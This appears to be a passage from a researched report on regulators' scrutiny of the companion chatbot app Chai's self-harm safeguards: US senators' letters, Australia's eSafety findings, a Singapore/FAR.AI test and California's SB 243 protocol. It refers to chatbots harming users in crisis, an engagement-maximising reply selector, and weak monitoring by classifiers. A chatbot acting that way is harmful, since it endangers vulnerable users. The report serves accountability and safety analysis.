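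The March improvement doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Lu and colleagues compare the app before and after, without a group of users who kept the old version, so a change in who used the app or what they talked about could have contributed. They also combine self-harm with three other categories, and sexual words very likely far outnumber self-harm words. They don't specify which March change they mean, but it is unlikely to have been the crisis warning, because adding text below a reply doesn't remove any words from it. If the company counted the warning's wording as part of the conversation, the warning would have raised the score slightly.

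The earlier dates are harder for Chai to explain because, by its own measure, the app became significantly safer in June 2022 and again in October, before Pierre began talking to Eliza.

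## What regulators asked and found about Chai's safeguards, 2025 and 2026

On 2 April 2025, US senators Alex Padilla of California and Peter Welch of Vermont wrote to William Beauchamp to ask for much of the evidence that his company's 2023 papers had left out. In their letter (Office of Senator Alex Padilla, 2025), they asked which safety measures the company had ever put into the app, when it had introduced each one, and what any studies or tests showed about how well they worked. They also asked about the training data, how many people worked on safety, when the company had hired them, and how it supported staff who had to read disturbing material.

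The senators were mainly worried about minors. They sent similar letters to the makers of Character.AI and Replika, two other companion apps. A 14-year-old in Florida had killed himself after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot. The senators wrote that at least two people had died by suicide since 2023 after extensive conversations with chatbots. They did not name the Belgian case, though the date suggests they were counting it. A press release from Senator Peter Welch's office, *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (2025), acknowledged that Chai had added crisis-intervention features but called the reliability of such systems unclear.

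Chai Research is not known to have answered the senators publicly. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, quotes a reply from Character.AI but none from Chai Research in its article on the letters, *AI Companions Can Be a Seductive Risk for Teens*. The company may have answered privately, since the senators asked only for a written response, and the letter did not oblige it to answer. State attorneys general also wrote to the company. According to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, 44 of them signed an open letter about harm to children. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked 13 companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safeguards such as safety testing and recall procedures, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

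### The Australian notice

On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices requiring Chai Research and the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI to answer questions about their safeguards. eSafety warned that a company that did not comply could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. The questions covered 1 July to 30 September 2025, a period that had already ended, so the companies could not improve their safeguards before describing them.

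eSafety published its summary, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, on 23 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research* (2026). It is the most detailed account of Chai's safeguards by anyone outside the company, and it is mostly about children. In a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 1% had used Chai. That would be about 25,000 children nationally, but the estimate is rough because 1% of the sample is only about 20 respondents. Chai Research told eSafety that it took no action when it found users below its own minimum age. Unlike Character.AI, it did not describe a separate version of the app for minors, so its answers about self-harm presumably apply to adults too.

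### How Chai Research described its system

Chai Research told eSafety that it used classifiers to judge the intent of a user's message instead of searching for particular words. If a classifier detected an intent to self-harm, the app sent the message to a different model instead of the ordinary chatbot. This model was trained to make clear that the message was not appropriate for the service, and the company said it also provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm".

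If rerouting worked as described, it was a much better design than the 2023 crisis warning, because it replaced a dangerous reply instead of adding a helpline underneath it. However, someone who has just confided in a trusted character may take "not appropriate" as a rebuke. That risk depends a good deal on the message's wording, which eSafety did not publish.

Chai Research said it used a reward model to prevent harmful chatbot replies on every model it hosted. In 2023 its reward model had picked the most engaging of four candidate replies. eSafety does not explain how the newer one worked. If it also chose among candidates, it would have made a harmful reply less likely, but the chatbot would still have sent one when all the candidates were harmful. A filter that blocks any reply below a set standard can reject every candidate.

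The company also fine-tuned its models on users' past conversations. It said it removed harmful content first and used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic outputs. Elsewhere, eSafety describes that score as a count of pornographic outputs, so it may not have covered self-harm.

eSafety asked all four companies whether they used sentiment analysis, which rates text as positive, negative or neutral and can help to show that a conversation is taking a bad turn. Chai Research said that it deliberately did not, because it considered this "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". There is something to that. A user who is happily writing a funeral scene produces a lot of negative text, while a message about joining a beloved character in paradise would probably score as positive. But fiction makes intent hard to judge as well. The classifier has to work out whether "I"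 means the user or a character the user is playing, and a person in real distress may choose to talk about it through a story.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. eSafety had in mind fine-tuned language models that can interpret context, intent and coded language, which sounds close to what Chai Research says it uses. A more important difference is how much of a conversation the software analyses. eSafety wanted companies to detect a gradual decline, while Chai Research described flagging individual messages. eSafety does not specify whether Chai's classifiers also took earlier messages into account. In a case like Pierre's, including those messages could determine whether the system detected anything.

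eSafety also asked for the error rate of every tool. Chai Research answered "high", "medium" or "low", depending on the tool, and gave no confidence scores, on the grounds that its systems were "often binary or heuristic-based". That may explain the missing confidence scores. It does not explain the missing error rates, since even a yes-or-no classifier makes mistakes that a company can count. eSafety did not publish which tools got which rating, so the self-harm classifier may have been one of those with a high error rate.

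### The conflict over crisis support

eSafety lists as a key finding that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a prompt, and its press release repeats this without qualification. The report also includes Chai Research's statement that the rerouted model gave "resources and de-escalation", but eSafety does not reconcile this with its finding.

The timing may explain it. In an answer about its safety testing, Chai Research said it was "rolling out a user message refusal and redirection system" for self-harm and child sexual abuse. eSafety also lists real-time redirection among the improvements the company had made, or intended to make, since it received the notice. Perhaps the system was missing or only partly running between July and September, and the company described a system it was still building. However, eSafety presents the rerouting answer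 as a description of the reporting period, and it labels some other changes, such as a new safety instruction at Nomi, as later ones.

The two statements may also rest on different answers. When eSafety asked what the company did about flagged prompts, Chai Research said that a specially trained model would tell the user that the text was inappropriate. In eSafety's summary, resources come up only in the company's answer on sentiment analysis. The regulator may have relied on the first answer, or it may have thought "resources" too vague to count as sending someone to help. It does not seem to have required anything sophisticated, since it credited Character.AI with using a list of terms to direct users to support. Alternatively, Chai Research may have answered the two questions inconsistently.

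eSafety's published material does not resolve the conflict. The full response might, because eSafety summarised the companies' responses and withheld some information. The 2023 crisis warning makes the finding more puzzling, because a helpline link directs users to help, and eSafety's report does not mention one at Chai.

### How many models the company checked

Chai ran on several models at once, and eSafety reported what percentage of them had safety checks. The model counts in brackets below are inferred from eSafety's percentages.

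| | Prompt checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in use | 33% (3 models) | 22% (2 models) |
| No tools | 22% (2 models) | 11% (1 model) |
| Hosted by an outside partner | 11% (1 model) | Not listed separately |
| Outside the scope of the question | 33% (3 models) | 67% (6 models) |

Nine is the smallest total that produces all these percentages, and the next is 18. Other figures in the report also fit nine. Chai Research had developed 44% of the models itself (four of nine), 22% were unmodified commercial models (two), and 33% were commercial models that someone had already fine-tuned (three). The company checked the training data of 75% of its own models (three of four).

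If there were nine models, the low percentages are less alarming than they look. eSafety did not expect checks on models meant mainly to analyse material for safety and quality, or output checks on models that only turn text into speech. That would leave three models that could generate text, images or video. Chai Research said it checked the outputs of every model it hosted, so the one without an output check was almost certainly the one hosted by the outside partner. The company said the partner checked prompts, "resulting in harmful outputs being blocked at the infrastructure level", but not the outputs themselves. eSafety's finding that Chai did not check outputs across all relevant models would then concern only that model.

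The one model without output checks might have written most of the app's replies or hardly any, so the share of models with checks doesn't show what share of conversations were checked. The two models without prompt checks might have been speech models, for which eSafety still expected a check, or chatbots answering people in distress.

### Staff and user reports

Chai Research reported 6.5 staff responsible for trust and safety on 30 September 2025. These included moderators, some of them contractors, and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. eSafety called the team limited but does not explain whether the half comes from adding up part-time work. Character.AI, a larger company, reported 37, while Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated trust and safety staff. The senators had asked Beauchamp for a similar figure six months earlier.

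Over the three months, Chai Research confirmed 28 user reports worldwide about self-harm material that broke its terms of service, compared with 504 about pornography. Character.AI confirmed 642 about self-harm, but the two companies' rates can't be compared without the number of users on each app. If Chai still had 2 million conversations a day, as it did in 2023, it confirmed about one self-harm report for every 6.6 million conversations. That rate is too low to reflect how often something went wrong, because people in a crisis are unlikely to stop and report a chatbot.

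eSafety's definition of self-harm material also limits what the number covers. It includes only material that encourages, promotes or gives instruction for suicide, deliberate self-injury or eating disorders. It doesn't include a user's message that life has become unbearable, or a chatbot's reply that changes the subject. A company could therefore remove all the material that meets the definition and still fail someone who needed help.

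### What nobody tested

eSafety did not run technical tests or independent research to verify what the companies told it. The threat of penalties gives the answers some weight, but a company can describe its system honestly and still be wrong about how well it works. Chai Research said that it red-teamed each model before release and regularly afterwards, meaning that testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour. It said that it had retrained its classifiers when this exposed failures. eSafety published no results from those tests. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, seems to have seen the problem too. In November 2026 she argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

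In October 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, working with the research organisation FAR.AI, reported more systematic testing. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* used 960 simulated crisis conversations of 20 turns each, with a language model checking every reply for harmful and protective behaviour. Character.AI and Replika were the only companion apps tested, so the results do not cover Chai. On those two apps, 77% to 93% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, contained five or more instances of harmful behaviour.

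### Changes after the notice

Chai Research told eSafety that it had later redirected prompts linked to certain harms, improved its tools for user reports, and ended free access in Australia. It wrote that as of 8 March 2026 "we currently do not provide free access to Chai in Australia". That was the day before the last of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect. People could still download the app, but eSafety noted that they needed a paid subscription to chat. An undated entry in eSafety's guide to apps describes Chai as a paid service with a free trial, so a short free period may remain in at least some countries.

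A subscription probably keeps some children out, although paying does not prove anyone's age. It does little for an adult in distress who is willing to pay. The new codes could help such adults more because they also require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information, according to eSafety's press release. A company that breaches a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

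eSafety has published no second report on Chai. Digital Policy Alert described the March findings as interim and expected a full report in May 2026, but this appears to be a misreading of a footnote about the survey of children. That survey came out later in the year as eSafety's *Talking to machines*. No entry in eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* named Chai by November 2026. Several entries withhold the provider's name, however, including two from May and June about missing age checks for generative AI, so the list does not rule out action against the company.

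Australia's Parliament went further on 25 November 2026, when it passed a law giving technology companies a duty to prevent online harm, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). During the debate, the lower house backed an amendment on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reported. The amendment comes closer to addressing the attachment that Beauchamp described with some pride in 2023, but it protects only children.

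### The protocol for California

Chai Research is based in California, where SB 243 now regulates companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* bars a company from letting such a chatbot engage with users unless the company maintains a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to crisis services. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

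Chai's *Safety Center*, an undated page that was online by June 2026, contains a "Self-Harm Prevention Protocol" that closely matches this. According to the page, the app scans every user message in real time for self-harm content, then refuses to answer or substitutes a safer reply. When a user expresses an intent to self-harm, the app also shows a notification referring them to crisis services. The page links to helplines in more than 175 countries, which addresses a question the founders left open in 2023.

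The page's wording is so close to SB 243's that compliance was very likely the purpose, although the page does not name the law. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), by contrast, cites the California code by section. The page is also Chai Research's clearest public commitment to both change the chatbot's reply and refer the user to help. Because the page is undated and describes the current system, it cannot show what the app did in the summer of 2025.

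The protocol has separate triggers for "self-harm content" and "self-harm intent" but doesn't define the difference, so some users may get a safer reply but no referral. It includes no error rates or test results. The law requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation but, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal pointed out, gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

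From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. This would be the first regular public figure on how often Chai's safeguard operates. The figure could rise because the classifiers had improved or because more users were in distress, and it will not include anyone whose message the classifiers missed.
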